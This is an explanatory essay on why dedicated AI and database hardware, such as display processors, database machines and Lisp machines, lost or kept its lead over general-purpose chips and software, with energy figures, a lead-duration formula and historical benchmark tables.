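# Dedicated AI hardware against software progress: why custom chips were overtaken, and where they were not

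## What a dedicated accelerator is and how one can be overtaken

A dedicated accelerator is a chip or machine that runs one kind of computation much faster or much more cheaply than a general-purpose processor, such as the CPU (central processing unit) in most computers. A CPU can run any program, and an accelerator gives up most of that flexibility in exchange for speed. Some accelerators are fixed-function, meaning they are wired to perform one operation, and users can change settings but cannot load a program. Others are programmable and can run software written after the chip was made. Programmability is a matter of degree, and designers have long argued about how much a chip should have.

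Engineers have built dedicated machines for artificial intelligence since the 1970s, including computers for Lisp (the programming language of early AI research), machines that only searched chess positions, and chips for small neural networks. Many of them lost their lead to programs on ordinary processors. A dedicated machine can lose its lead in several ways, only some of which involve software, so the usual summary that software beat hardware is too simple. It also leaves out the dedicated chips that kept their lead, such as the circuits that compress and play video.

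### Where the energy goes

To add two numbers, a CPU fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, finds the two numbers, carries them to an arithmetic circuit, adds them and stores the result. Only one of these steps is the addition. The textbook *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) gives the example of a dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers pair by pair and adds up the products. A CPU normally does this in a loop, so it also has to keep a loop counter that has nothing to do with the answer. A circuit wired for dot products needs no loop counter and fetches no instructions.

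A CPU instruction uses far more energy on overhead than on arithmetic. *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* (Dally, Turakhia and Han, 2020) puts the energy of a 32-bit addition at 63 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a millionth of a billionth of a joule). A CPU instruction that performs the same addition, on a chip of the same manufacturing generation, takes more than 250,000 femtojoules. Moving data also takes much more energy than arithmetic. *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (Hennessy and Patterson, 2019) estimates that reading from a small on-chip memory takes about 200 times as much energy as an addition.

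A whole application is a better test than a single instruction. In *Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips*, Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues (2011) ran a high-definition video compression program on a design with four general-purpose processors. It used 500 times as much energy as an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), a chip built for that one job. Each frame took about 8.6 billion instructions at 140 picojoules (140,000 femtojoules) apiece, or 1.2 joules. The arithmetic operations, on whole numbers of 8 to 16 bits, needed only a few hundred femtojoules each.

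Hameed and colleagues then estimated that eliminating the energy used to fetch instructions would improve the processor's efficiency by less than a third. Removing everything except the arithmetic units would make it about 20 times as efficient, so arithmetic accounted for roughly a twentieth of the energy. The ASIC would still be 25 times as efficient as this stripped-down processor, presumably in large part because the processor's arithmetic circuits are wider than video data needs.

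Adding instructions that work on many numbers at once cut the processor's energy use tenfold, but it still used 50 times as much as the ASIC. Adding custom circuits for each stage of the compression, including one that compares 256 pairs of pixels in a single step, and connecting them to the processor as new instructions brought its energy use within a factor of three of the ASIC's. So the energy overhead of programmability is mostly per instruction, and a chip that does hundreds of operations per instruction can make it small.

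Estimates of the possible gain vary widely. *Arch2030*, a research agenda for chip designers (Ceze, Hill and Wenisch, 2016), puts it at up to 10,000 times per operation and cites the video study, which gives an overall figure of 500 times.

The gain also depends on the type of computation. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, list four properties that favour specialised hardware: many calculations that can run in parallel, a regular and predictable pattern, few memory accesses, and low numerical precision. Neural networks have all four. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from many adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Running one consists mostly of matrix multiplication, which combines two grids of numbers into a third, where each entry is a dot product. A circuit block that does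 this is called a matrix unit. Training sets the weights from example data, and inference runs the finished network on new input. According to Hennessy and Patterson, inference regularly works with 4- to 16-bit integers, while training uses 32-bit or often 16-bit floating-point numbers.

The GPU (graphics processing unit) began as a chip for drawing images and does thousands of simple calculations in parallel. Thompson and Spanuth compare an Nvidia GPU that performs 3,584 calculations at once with an Intel CPU that performs 28 but runs at about three times the clock speed. They class the GPU as a specialised processor because most software cannot run on it. However, programmers have been able to write ordinary parallel programs for GPUs since about 2007, and the GPU has become the general-purpose alternative that sellers of neural-network chips have to beat.

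A dedicated chip has less to gain over a GPU that already has specialised instructions. Nvidia's V100 GPU has a matrix instruction that performs 128 operations at a time, and Dally and colleagues estimate that 77 per cent of its energy goes into arithmetic. A dedicated chip could therefore save at most 23 per cent of the energy used for that operation, though it might save more by moving data more efficiently. Dally is Nvidia's chief scientist, so the estimate comes from a competitor of dedicated-chip makers, but the reasoning is the same as in the video study. An accelerator's lead is how many times faster it is, or how many times cheaper per unit of work, than the best general-purpose alternative at the same date. The same chip can have a large lead over CPUs but only a small one over GPUs.

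### The price of a fixed design

The gain from a specialised chip has to be weighed against its fixed costs, which buyers of an ordinary processor share with millions of other people. Thompson and Spanuth put the fixed cost of a specialised chip at about $80 million in 2018 with the newest manufacturing technology, and about $30 million with an older one. A fixed cost of $80 million adds $8 to the cost of each chip if 10 million are made, but $8,000 if only 10,000 are made. Ceze and colleagues concluded in 2016 that specialised designs had succeeded commercially only in enormous markets such as video games and mobile video.

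Costs have risen since. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) estimates that at the 2-nanometre generation, a set of masks, the stencils that print a chip's pattern, alone costs more than $30 million. This makes mistakes expensive, and checking the design often accounts for more than half of total spending, according to *Design Conductor* (2026). The largest buyers commit billions of dollars to one generation of data-centre accelerator, years before it is switched on, according to *Coco* (2026), a paper on an AI assistant for the designers of Google's neural-network chips.

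An accelerator can also be overtaken during its design time, the time from fixing a design to having it in use. *Democratizing Domain-Specific Computing* (2022) gives more than 18 months from initial design to first working silicon, and longer to volume production. The chip's workload may change in the meantime. Google's assumptions about future AI models change every quarter, and according to *Coco*, these changes can shift a new chip's projected advantage over its predecessor by tens of per cent.

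Accelerators may soon take less time to design. *Design Conductor 2.0* describes an AI agent that designed and checked an accelerator for neural-network inference in about 80 hours. The design worked on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure after manufacture, but it was not made into a chip of its own. Making the masks and manufacturing the chip still take as much time and money as before.

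### Ways to lose a lead

The dedicated word processor, a 1970s machine for typing documents, is an everyday example of dedicated hardware being overtaken. Personal computers soon replaced it (Loukides, 2022, *The General Purpose Pendulum*). Quite different events could have caused this.

Personal computers might have become so fast and cheap that even a mediocre typing program on one of them matched the dedicated word processor. This is *hardware catch-up*, in which general-purpose chips improve fast enough to erase the lead. Or somebody might have written a much better typing program, so that a computer that had been too slow could now keep pace. This is *software catch-up*, in which better programs or compilers (the tools that translate a program into a chip's instructions) let general-purpose chips do the same task faster. Or the office might have switched from typed letters to e-mail,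 for which the word processor is useless. This is an *algorithm change*, in which the same task, here getting messages to customers, comes to be done by a different computation that the dedicated machine does badly or not at all.

Now suppose the improvement is a better spelling dictionary that the owner can load into either machine. Typing improves on both, and the gap between them stays the same. This is a *portable improvement*, the kind that people most often mistake for software overtaking hardware.

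Finally, a dedicated chip can fail commercially while it is still the fastest at its task. This has happened to real chips. *Ianus*, a 2005 plan by Belletti, Campos and colleagues for a machine to simulate magnetic materials, estimated from published specifications how fast two new specialised processors would run the simulation. Both the Cell, from IBM, Sony and Toshiba, and a chip from the company ClearSpeed came out almost ten times as fast as a high-end ordinary processor. Thompson and Spanuth report that the Cell went into the PlayStation 3 in 2006 and that its makers dropped the line three years later, partly because it was so hard to program. They also report that ClearSpeed shrank after three years for lack of sales.

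A change of algorithm can also help an accelerator. Dally and colleagues describe Darwin, a chip that pieces together DNA sequences. The standard software spent most of its time filtering out unpromising matches, because aligning sequences in detail is slow on a CPU. Building the same algorithm in hardware would have gained only a factor of 4 or 5, since filtering depends on memory. The designers instead cut the filtering 200-fold, accepted 560 times as much alignment, and gave that work to a circuit that aligns sequences 150,000 times faster than a CPU. The net gain was a factor of more than 200. Programmers tend to choose algorithms that suit the hardware they have, so when a popular algorithm fits a new chip poorly, a different algorithm for the same task sometimes fits well.

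### How long a lead lasts

Suppose that on the day engineers freeze a design, it promises to be k times as fast as the best general-purpose chip then on sale. From that day the general-purpose side improves by a factor g every year and the frozen design does not improve at all. After t years the lead has shrunk to k / g^t. It is gone when g^t = k, and taking logarithms gives

t = ln k / ln g

With a tenfold lead and general-purpose chips that improve by half each year (k = 10, g = 1.5), t is 2.303 / 0.405, or 5.7 years. If the design takes three years, general-purpose chips will have improved 1.5³ = 3.4 times by delivery, so the lead will have shrunk to about threefold and will last another 2.7 years. A design with k below 3.4 would already be behind at delivery.

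Belletti and colleagues drew the same picture and called the useful part a "window of competitiveness". They assumed that ordinary computers double in speed every 18 months (g = 1.59) and wanted a window of at least a few years. They also wanted the machine itself to "make the problem grow old", and worried that physicists would lose interest in the problem first.

The result is very sensitive to g, and g has changed a great deal. Hennessy and Patterson chart the yearly gain of CPUs since the late 1970s. A tenfold lead fares as follows at the rates of their last four periods:

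| Period | CPU gain per year | Years until the lead is gone | Years left after a three-year design time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1980s to early 2000s | 52% | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| The multicore years that followed | 23% | 11.1 | 8.1 |
| Early 2010s | 12% | 20.3 | 17.3 |
| Late 2010s | 3% | 78 | 75 |

If CPUs improve by only 3 per cent a year, something other than faster CPUs will end the accelerator's lead before the 78 years are up, most likely an algorithm change or the accelerator's own successor. These rates are also for ordinary programs on CPUs, so the calculation for a chip that competes with GPUs should use the GPU's rate of improvement.

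Electric motors show what happens when g stays close to 1. Thompson and Spanuth recall that in the 1910s a sewing machine with its own motor cost $35, while Hamilton-Beach sold a universal home motor for $11.50 that could drive several appliances. General-purpose motors did not improve as quickly as computer chips later did, and every blender and fan now has its own motor. Had they improved that quickly, kitchens might still use one shared motor. Thompson and Spanuth build this reasoning into an economic model of when a custom chip is worth its cost.

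Software gains count towards g only if the accelerator cannot use them. Suppose general-purpose hardware improves by a factor h a year and software by a factor s. If none of the software gain carries over to the accelerator, then g = h × s. If all of it carries over, the accelerator speeds up by s as well, the two factors cancel, and g = h. For an accelerator with a tenfold lead, when general-purpose hardware improves by 20 per cent a year and software doubles in efficiency every year, the lead lasts 2.6 years if none of the software gain carries over and 12.6 years if all of it does.

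A neural network that gives equally good answers with half as many matrix multiplications is a portable improvement. It helps any chip with a matrix unit, so it doesn't change the accelerator's lead. A compiler that makes better use of a CPU's instructions helps only the CPU. Many improvements fall between these two, and whether the accelerator benefits from them depends on how programmable it is. If the more efficient network needs an operation that a fixed-function chip lacks, only the GPU benefits, even though the saving was portable in principle.

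The formula describes a lead that shrinks at a steady rate, but a better algorithm can push k below 1 the week it is published.

### What counts as evidence

A claim that general-purpose machines overtook a dedicated one needs a comparison at the same task, date and price. Such comparisons are hard to make, as the video study shows. One of its tables lists 2,023 millijoules per frame for optimised software on an Intel processor and 4 for the ASIC. But the software used shortcuts that made its compression 20 per cent worse, its high-definition figure is scaled up from a smaller picture, and the ASIC's figure is scaled from an older manufacturing process. Any one of these differences could change which came out ahead if the gap were twofold, though they are too small to close a 500-fold gap.

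An accelerator has to be compared with a general-purpose chip running well-optimized code. Hennessy and Patterson report that a matrix multiplication written in Python, a convenient but slow programming language, ran more than 62,000 times faster on the same chip after programmers rewrote it to use all the chip's features. An accelerator 1,000 times faster than the Python version would be about 60 times slower than the rewritten one.

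Comparing machines of different ages can mislead in the other direction. A five-year-old dedicated machine may lose to a new computer only because of its age. It matters whether a dedicated machine built in the same year as the new computer, with that year's manufacturing, would also have lost, or whether its makers had already stopped for lack of customers.

*High-Performance Special-Purpose Computers in Science* (1998) makes a good comparison on date and price between the GRAPE machines, which computed gravitational forces for astronomers, and the first general-purpose computer of similar speed. That computer, the 9,000-processor ASCI Red, was completed in late 1997 and cost about $50 million.

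Where the old programs and chips survive, running the old program on the new chip and the new program on the old chip shows how much of the catch-up came from hardware and how much from software. If general-purpose computing closed a tenfold gap, and the old program runs five times faster on the new chip while the new program runs twice as fast on the old one, then hardware accounts for about 70 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale and software for the rest. If the new program does a different computation altogether, it also needs to be run on the dedicated machine. If it runs well there, the improvement was portable and the dedicated machine keeps its lead.

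## Display processors and database machines, 1968 to 1983

The best-known description of how dedicated hardware evolves comes from computer graphics and predates the AI machines. In the 1960s Ivan Sutherland, who had written the pioneering drawing program Sketchpad, and his colleague T. H. Myer set out to design a computer display and found that their improvements kept bringing them back to where they had started. They called this the "wheel of reincarnation" in *On the Design of Display Processors* (Myer and Sutherland, 1968).

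### The wheel of reincarnation

Displays of the early 1960s could only flash single points. To show each one, the computer loaded its x and y coordinates and issued a plot command. On an IBM 704 this took about 140 microseconds, so the computer could redraw a picture of 1,000 points about seven times a second if it did nothing else. The screen went dark whenever the computer did other work.

As Sutherland told the story, designers extended the display hardware one sensible step at a time. They began with a display channel, a circuit that read a list of coordinates from memory and plotted them without help from the computer. Programs often needed to change one part of a picture and leave the rest alone, so designers added an instruction that sent the channel to another part of memory for its next points. The letter A might appear on the screen a dozen times, so they added a subroutine call,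 which let the channel draw the same list of points at a new position and then resume where it had left off. The main computer was also spending too much time working out which points lay on each straight line, so they next gave the display hardware arithmetic and conditional tests to do this itself.

By then the channel was a small computer, and with one more register (a storage slot for a number) it could have calculated circles as well. But the calculation interfered with keeping the picture on the screen, which was the original problem. The obvious remedy was to give the display processor a simple channel of its own to read a list of points.

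Myer and Sutherland started with a simple scheme for their own display processor and added features until they had "a full-fledged computer with some special graphics features". Then they felt compelled to add a subsidiary processor, which also began to grow. Each time through this cycle, the designer returns to the original simple design with one more general-purpose computer added.

They broke out of this cycle by considering the whole system, not only the display. A display channel needs enough instructions to count as a small processor, but they concluded that any further computing power is better added to the main system, where every program can use it. Much depends on how far the display is from the main computer. Ninke's *A Satellite Display Console System for a Multi-Access Central Computer* described a Bell Labs console, the GRAPHIC-2, that worked over an ordinary telephone line.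 Such a line carries little data, so the console had its own small general-purpose computer as well as a display processor. A display in the same room as the main computer doesn't need its own general-purpose computer.

Most programmers know the wheel in a different form, from the Jargon File, a dictionary of hacker slang. In its entry *wheel of reincarnation*, engineers move a function to special hardware for speed, and that hardware grows more powerful. Somebody then notices that supporting two unlike processors is inefficient and folds the function back into the main CPU, and the cycle begins again. Myer and Sutherland's wheel has no such step. Each trip adds another computer, and they stopped the wheel by moving the work to the shared system, which is close to what the Jargon File treats as a stage of the cycle.

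In neither version does a faster CPU or a better program overtake the display processor. Myer and Sutherland's dedicated design gradually became general-purpose because its designers kept finding reasons to make it more programmable. The wheel does not have to keep turning, either. Graphics chips later went from fixed stages to programmable ones, and the programmer Rob Pike (2023), in *Porting the SysIII kernel*, remarked that the wheel seemed "finally to have rusted in place".

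### Processors on the disk

Database researchers of the 1970s also moved work to special hardware, but they ran into a limit that better processors could not remove. A database stores tables of rows, and many queries select rows by their contents, such as everyone named Smith in a telephone book. Without an index (a lookup structure that points to the matching rows), the computer has to read the whole table from disk. The researchers proposed putting processors next to the disk to filter out unwanted rows before they reached the main computer.

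The proposals differed mainly in how many processors they gave each disk. A disk surface holds its data on concentric tracks:

- A *processor-per-track* machine had a read head and a processor for every track, and could search the whole disk in one rotation. RAP, a University of Toronto design, consisted of identical cells, each with a processor and a block of memory such as one track of a disk or drum.
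- A *processor-per-head* machine used a normal disk drive, which has one head per surface on a moving arm, but read all the surfaces at once. Hsiao (1979), in *Collected Readings on a Database Computer DBC*, described such a machine from Ohio State University.
- A *processor-per-disk* machine had a single processor that filtered the ordinary output of a drive.

Some designers instead placed a pool of processors around a shared fast memory between the disk and the main computer. DIRECT, which David DeWitt proposed at the University of Wisconsin in 1977, worked this way.

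Much database machine research relied on new storage technologies, such as bubble memory and charge-coupled devices (CCDs), that never became cheap enough. According to the Computer History Museum's *Innovative Ideas & Stepping Stones Part I*, companies spent an estimated $1 billion on bubble memory research before hard disks and semiconductor memory overtook it in the 1980s. Magnetic disks also overtook CCDs. These advances in conventional storage would have hurt database machines however good their processors were.

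### Why the extra processors would sit idle

DeWitt and Haran Boral, who had both worked on DIRECT, then argued that highly parallel database machines made little sense even with ordinary disks. Boral and DeWitt (1983), in *Database Machines*, subtitled their paper "An Idea Whose Time Has Passed?". Their argument concerns disk bandwidth, the rate at which a disk delivers data. Suppose a disk delivers B bytes a second and one processor can search P bytes a second. The disk can then keep

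n = B / P

processors busy, and any others wait for data. For a simple search, Boral and DeWitt found that two or three conventional processors could keep up with a conventional disk. A machine with 100 processors on one disk would leave at least 97 of them idle.

The trend made this worse, as forecasters expected disk throughput to double while processor speeds rose by much larger factors. If processors became ten times as fast in that time, n would fall from 3 to 0.6, and one processor would be more than enough. On this argument, the custom processors had no lead over general-purpose chips in the first place.

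Boral and DeWitt saw two ways to get data to the processors faster. One was a custom controller that would read the same track on many ordinary disks at the same time. The other was a cache of 100 to 200 megabytes to hold data for reuse and data fetched in advance. In 1983, the computers on which DeWitt and his colleagues were testing databases had only 2 to 6 megabytes of memory.

Those tests also gave a first measurement of DIRECT. In *Benchmarking Database Systems*, Bitton, DeWitt and Turbyfill (1983) had it select 100 rows from a table of 10,000. This took 62.5 seconds with one processor, 43.5 with two, 41.0 with three and 43.0 with four. They blamed the disk drive, but by their own estimate the disk could deliver the whole table in 8 seconds, and DIRECT spent 20 of its 43 seconds passing messages between its processors and their controller. So the test is probably better evidence that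 coordinating processors takes time than that disks are slow.

The experimenters ran the same queries on a commercial database machine, the Britton-Lee IDM 500, and on INGRES, a database program, on a VAX minicomputer. Britton-Lee had shipped about 200 machines by April 1983, and the IDM was apparently the first database machine to sell in volume. An optional circuit board, the Database Accelerator, ran a few common tasks at high speed. The experimenters could switch it off, which allowed a rare direct comparison of the machine with and without its dedicated hardware. The table gives times in seconds. The join query combines two tables, matching the 10,000 rows of one with 1,000 rows selected from the other.

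| System | Select 100 rows, no index | Select 100 rows, with index | Join, no index | Join, with index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial INGRES on a VAX | 38.4 | 3.9 | 108 | 54 |
| IDM 500, accelerator off | 31.7 | 2.0 | over 18,000 | 31 |
| IDM 500, accelerator on | 21.6 | 1.5 | over 18,000 | 23 |
| DIRECT, four processors | 43.0 | 43.0 | 613 | 613 |

Even with its accelerator, the IDM took more than five hours to do the join without an index. It compared every row of one table with every row of the other, a total of 10 million pairs. INGRES sorted both tables and then went through them side by side, which took roughly 150,000 comparisons. When Bitton and colleagues split the IDM's query into steps and had it build an index halfway through, its time fell to 108 seconds, the same as that of INGRES. So a better algorithm could be used on either machine, and the IDM was slow only because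 its software didn't use one. DIRECT had the same weakness. It ran a parallel version of the all-pairs method on four processors and took almost six times as long as INGRES did on one.

The IDM was the fastest system in the table when it used an index, but its dedicated accelerator accounted for the smaller part of its advantage. The rest of the machine ran on a Zilog Z8000, a standard microprocessor, under an operating system Britton-Lee had written for database work. On the indexed join, the Z8000 and this software were 1.7 times as fast as INGRES without the accelerator, which increased the speed by a further factor of 1.3. Across all the queries Bitton and colleagues reported, the accelerator's speedup ranged from none, on two of the single-row updates, to a factor of 1.8.

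CPUs improved by 52 per cent a year from the mid-1980s, fast enough to erase a lead of 1.8 times in 1.4 years and the accelerator's 1.47-times gain on the unindexed selection in 11 months. Britton-Lee could have built faster boards, and the tests measured speed for one user at a time, not price. But the company failed commercially. In *Database machines and data warehouse appliances* (2008), the industry analyst Curt Monash recalls that it never really took off, renamed itself ShareBase and sold out to its rival Teradata.

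### Parallel databases on ordinary parts

Nine years after the critique, DeWitt reviewed the field again, this time with Jim Gray of Digital Equipment Corporation. In *Parallel Database Systems*, DeWitt and Gray (1992) judged the 1983 hardware forecasts fairly accurate and wrote that "special-purpose database machines have indeed failed". But they said the critics, including DeWitt, had been wrong about parallel databases, which by then were beginning to displace mainframes for the largest jobs.

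The successful systems gave each processor its own memory and disks, an arrangement called *shared-nothing*. The software split each table across all the disks, each processor searched its own part, and only the results travelled over the network. Each added processor brought more disk bandwidth, so the limit B / P applied to each processor's disks rather than to the whole machine. This resembled Boral and DeWitt's idea of reading many disks at once but needed no custom controller. The ratio of processors to disks had also moved as they expected. Tandem, one of the successful vendors, attached about ten disks to each processor.

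Sharing nothing also avoids interference, the small slowdown that each new processor imposes on the others when they compete for the same memory or disks. If each added processor slows the rest by 1 per cent, n processors do n × 0.99^(n−1) times the work of one. Output peaks at about 37 times that of a single processor, with 100 processors. With 1,000, the machine does about 4 per cent of the work of a single processor.

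The spread of relational databases, which were only just reaching the market in 1983, made the software possible. Users query them in the language SQL, stating which rows they want but not how to find them, so the database system can divide a query among hundreds of processors without any change to the user's program. DeWitt and Gray call this parallelism an unanticipated benefit, since SQL's designers had wanted to make programmers more productive.

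General-purpose microprocessors overtook the dedicated database machine once they became very cheap and new software let hundreds of them work on one query. DeWitt and Gray put the price of mainframe computing at $25,000 per MIPS (million instructions per second) and that of microprocessors at $250. On a standard transaction test, Tandem's system cost about a third as much as comparable mainframes for the same work.

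The new software did not rule out special hardware. Splitting tables across disks largely carries over to custom hardware, because a designer can put a custom circuit beside each disk as easily as an ordinary processor. The Super Database Computer at the University of Tokyo, a shared-nothing machine, took a similar approach, with a hardware sorting engine in each module. DeWitt and Gray left open whether the engine would be worth its cost.

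Teradata is only partly an exception to the failure of database machines. It had built shared-nothing systems since 1978 and sold them for database work alone, some with more than 100 processors. But the processors, memories and disks were all commodity parts, and the main special hardware was the Ynet, the network that connected the processors. By 1992 the computer company NCR had announced a version of Teradata's software for Unix machines with Intel processors.

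In the 2000s Netezza sold machines for analysing large databases, with an FPGA beside each disk that discarded unwanted rows and columns as they came off the drive. The machines combined the processor-per-disk design of the 1970s with shared-nothing software and a chip that Netezza could reconfigure. IBM bought the company in 2010 for about $1.7 billion.

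## Lisp machines and Japan's Fifth Generation computers, 1974 to 1995

In 1974, a group at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory began building computers designed to run the programming language Lisp. Many AI researchers programmed in Lisp on large machines that they shared. Dan Weinreb, who later helped found Symbolics, one of the companies that sold Lisp machines, recalls in *Rebuttal to Stallman’s Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI* that fifteen researchers at the laboratory shared one computer with a 1-megahertz processor and 2 megabytes of memory. The MIT group wanted each researcher to have a whole computer that ran Lisp well. According to Symbolics, the group's first machine, the CONS, was running in 1976, and an improved one, the CADR, followed in 1978.

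Lisp machines were a $200 million market by 1986, according to *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), a study of 1980s AI companies. By early 1993, both companies that came out of the MIT laboratory had filed for bankruptcy, and Lisp ran well on ordinary workstations.

### What Lisp asked of a computer

Lisp builds both its data and its programs out of lists. A list is a chain of cells in memory, each holding the address of an item and the address of the next cell. On the PDP-10, a shared computer of the 1970s, a cell took up one 36-bit word, which left 18 bits for each address. Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues point out in *Symbolics, Inc* that this limited the size of Lisp programs, because 18 bits can distinguish only 2^18 = 262,144 locations. Large expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists, needed far more.

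Lisp also leaves data types open until the program runs. The same variable can hold a whole number at one moment and a list the next, so the computer has to check the data's type before each operation. Lisp programs constantly create new cells without freeing them, so the system has to find the cells that nothing refers to any more and reuse them, a process called garbage collection.

The Symbolics 3600 family, which came out of the MIT work, did much of this in hardware. Moon's *Symbolics Architecture* (1987) describes its 36-bit memory words. A number used 32 of the bits and an address 28, and the rest held a *tag* that gave the type of the data. Two of the spare bits could also record that the next item of a list was in the next word, so the machine could leave out the address and store a two-item list in two words instead of four. The garbage collector used the tags to identify which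 words were addresses. The tags increased memory use by about 10 per cent.

Symbolics built common Lisp functions, such as fetching the first item of a list, into the processor as single instructions. More complicated ones ran in microcode, a store of low-level steps inside the chip set. Compiled programs were therefore short. In an example from Graylin and colleagues, a factorial function took 16 instructions and 576 bits on the PDP-10, and 10 instructions and 160 bits on the CADR.

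Lisp programs also tend to consist of many small functions that call one another. The 3600 kept each call's arguments and temporary results on a stack, an area of memory that grows with each call and shrinks with each return. It held the top 1,024 words of the stack in a separate, fast memory that acted as a cache, and it could call a function and return from it in fewer than 20 clock cycles.

Lisp machines were very programmable for dedicated hardware. According to *The Lisp Machine* (Withington, 1991), early models let users load new microcode. Symbolics also offered Fortran, C and Ada. The machines' advantage was the checking and bookkeeping they did alongside each instruction.

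### One addition on two kinds of machine

When a Lisp program adds a and b, the 3600 runs a single Add instruction. According to Moon, the stack cache supplies the two values, and the arithmetic unit adds them as if they were whole numbers and checks whether the result is too large. A floating-point unit, if the machine has one, starts adding them as if they were floating-point numbers. Meanwhile, the tag processor checks their types. If both are whole numbers, the sum is ready after one clock cycle of about 200 nanoseconds, and the checks add no time. Otherwise, microcode finishes the addition in the right format or calls a Lisp function to do it.

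An ordinary processor has no tag hardware, so the Lisp compiler has to spell out the checks as instructions. Ragharan and Galant (1992), in *Analysis of a Benchmark Suite to Evaluate Mixed Numeric and Symbolic Processing*, a NASA study, describe how Lucid Common Lisp, a Lisp system for ordinary computers, did this. It used 30 bits of a 32-bit word for a small whole number and kept the two lowest bits as a marker. An addition then goes roughly as follows:

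1. Test the marker bits of a.
2. Jump to a general routine if a is not a small whole number.
3. Test the marker bits of b.
4. Jump to the general routine if b is not one.
5. Add.
6. Jump to the general routine if the result does not fit.

That makes six instructions, while the Lisp machine needs one. Lucid's designers could at least avoid removing the markers before adding. If the marker is 00 at the end of the word, the integer a is stored as 4a, and since 4a + 4b = 4(a + b), the sum already has the correct marker.

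With a type declaration, the programmer states that a and b will always be small whole numbers. A compiler set to favour speed over safety then leaves out every step but the fifth. The risk is that the programmer is wrong. Withington gives the example of adding 2,147,483,647 to itself. Lisp normally returns 4,294,967,294, while C, which doesn't check for overflow, returns −2. Declared Lisp with its checks switched off can make the same error.

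Declarations save even more on floating-point numbers. Without them, Lisp on an ordinary computer often stores each number in its own piece of memory and passes around its address, which is called boxing. Every intermediate result takes up new memory that the garbage collector must later reclaim. On a DEC 8800 minicomputer, Ragharan and Galant timed Linpack, a program that solves systems of equations, at 657 seconds without declarations and 157 with them. Adding enough memory to avoid garbage collection cut the time further, to 81 seconds.

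Type declarations did not speed up Boyer, a small theorem prover that works on symbols and lists and rarely uses numbers. They also speed up Lisp machines very little, because those machines already check types in parallel. Almost all the gain from better use of declarations therefore goes to ordinary computers, which makes it a case of software catching up with dedicated hardware.

### What the benchmarks showed

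Boyer is one of the test programs that Richard Gabriel collected at Stanford between 1981 and 1984, which became the usual way to compare Lisp systems. GigaMos Systems' *Gabriel Benchmarks*, a table dated 23 December 1987 and marked confidential, gives times in seconds for several machines. GigaMos had bought the remains of Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI), the rival to Symbolics from the same MIT laboratory, and was developing a new Lisp processor, the K.

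| Benchmark | Symbolics 3600 | TI Explorer II | Sun 3/260 | Sun 4/260 | GigaMos K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAK (function calls, small whole numbers) | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| BOYER (theorem prover) | 11.99 | 6.03 | 6.58 | 3.40 | 1.76 |
| TRAVERSE (walking through linked records) | 49.95 | 35.02 | 25.24 | 6.51 | 10.27 |
| TRIANG (puzzle search in arrays) | 151.70 | 80.99 | 71.83 | 28.14 | 42.60 |
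| FFT (floating-point arithmetic) | 4.75 | – | 69.46 | – | – |

The Suns were general-purpose workstations. The 3/260 used a standard microprocessor, the Motorola 68020. The 4/260 used SPARC, Sun's own RISC (reduced instruction set computer) design, which runs simple instructions at a high rate. The 4/260 was 3.5 to 7.7 times as fast as the 3600 on the first four programs. The 3/260 also beat the 3600 on those four but was nearly 15 times slower on FFT, probably because of boxing.

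The comparison is unfair to the 3600 in two ways. First, the 3600 was the oldest machine in the table. Symbolics had planned to ship it in 1982, and its times probably come from Gabriel's study, which ended in 1984. An optional instruction-fetch unit cut those times by about a quarter. Second, the Sun programs were fully declared. GigaMos Systems noted this and predicted that, under the same conditions, the Sun times would rise to multiples of those of the Explorer II, a Lisp machine from Texas Instruments.

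Ragharan and Galant's tests nearly check that prediction, because they ran the programs without declarations on a later Symbolics, the 3675, and on a Sun-4. Their Symbolics took twice as long on Boyer as the 3600 had in the GigaMos table, so only ratios within each study mean much. On Triangle, the Sun took roughly twice as long as the Symbolics, although with declarations a Sun had been more than five times as fast as the 3600. On Linpack, the Sun used 384 seconds of processor time and the Symbolics 130. But on Boyer, a theorem prover, the Sun needed 5.9 seconds and the Symbolics 25.5. So declarations accounted for most of the Sun's advantage in programs full of numbers and arrays, but none of it in Boyer, where the Sun was faster without them.

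Moon objected that Gabriel's programs were written in a 1970 dialect of Lisp and ignored paging, object-oriented programming and the other features Symbolics had designed for. The complaint is fair, though few other computers could have run a program that relied on those features.

### How much of the catch-up was hardware

The Boyer benchmark is the best guide here because declarations do not affect it. Moon compared three machines with a basic cycle of about 200 nanoseconds: a Symbolics 3640, a VAX-11/780 minicomputer and a 68020 with its results scaled down to 10 megahertz. The Symbolics ran Boyer 2.1 times as fast as the 68020, even though the Symbolics had full checking on and the 68020 had its checks off. The Lisp design itself gave the Symbolics a lead of about this size. On a Fortran test, the VAX was 1.8 times faster than the Symbolics.

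The compiler also affected speed. The Symbolics was 1.75 times as fast as a VAX running one Lisp system and 3.9 times as fast as the same VAX running another, so choosing the better Lisp system more than doubled the VAX's speed.

The 68020 in the Sun 3/260 ran at 25 megahertz, 2.5 times the clock speed of Moon's. If speed rises in step with the clock, the faster chip goes from 2.1 times slower than the Symbolics to 1.2 times faster. In the GigaMos table it is 1.8 times faster than the 3600, a close relative of the 3640. The remaining factor of about 1.5 therefore comes from better compilers and whatever the Sun gained from a better memory system. On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the catch-up came from hardware.

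The growth rates give a rougher estimate. Gabriel, in *Performance and Evaluation of Lisp Systems*, reports that some Lisp systems became two to three times faster overall during his four-year study, as their programmers saw the results and revised their code. That is a gain of 19 to 32 per cent a year. With CPUs improving by 52 per cent a year, hardware would supply 60 to 70 per cent of the combined gain. Some of these systems may have been Lisp machines, which would reduce the software share further.

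The RISC chips were faster mainly because they ran at a higher clock rate. The MIPS workstation in the NASA study had a 40-nanosecond cycle, one-fifth as long as the Symbolics machine's, and was 3.4 times as fast on the Boyer benchmark. The Symbolics did about 1.5 times as much work per cycle. General-purpose chips of the time could close a 1.5-fold gap in one year and a 2.1-fold gap in less than two.

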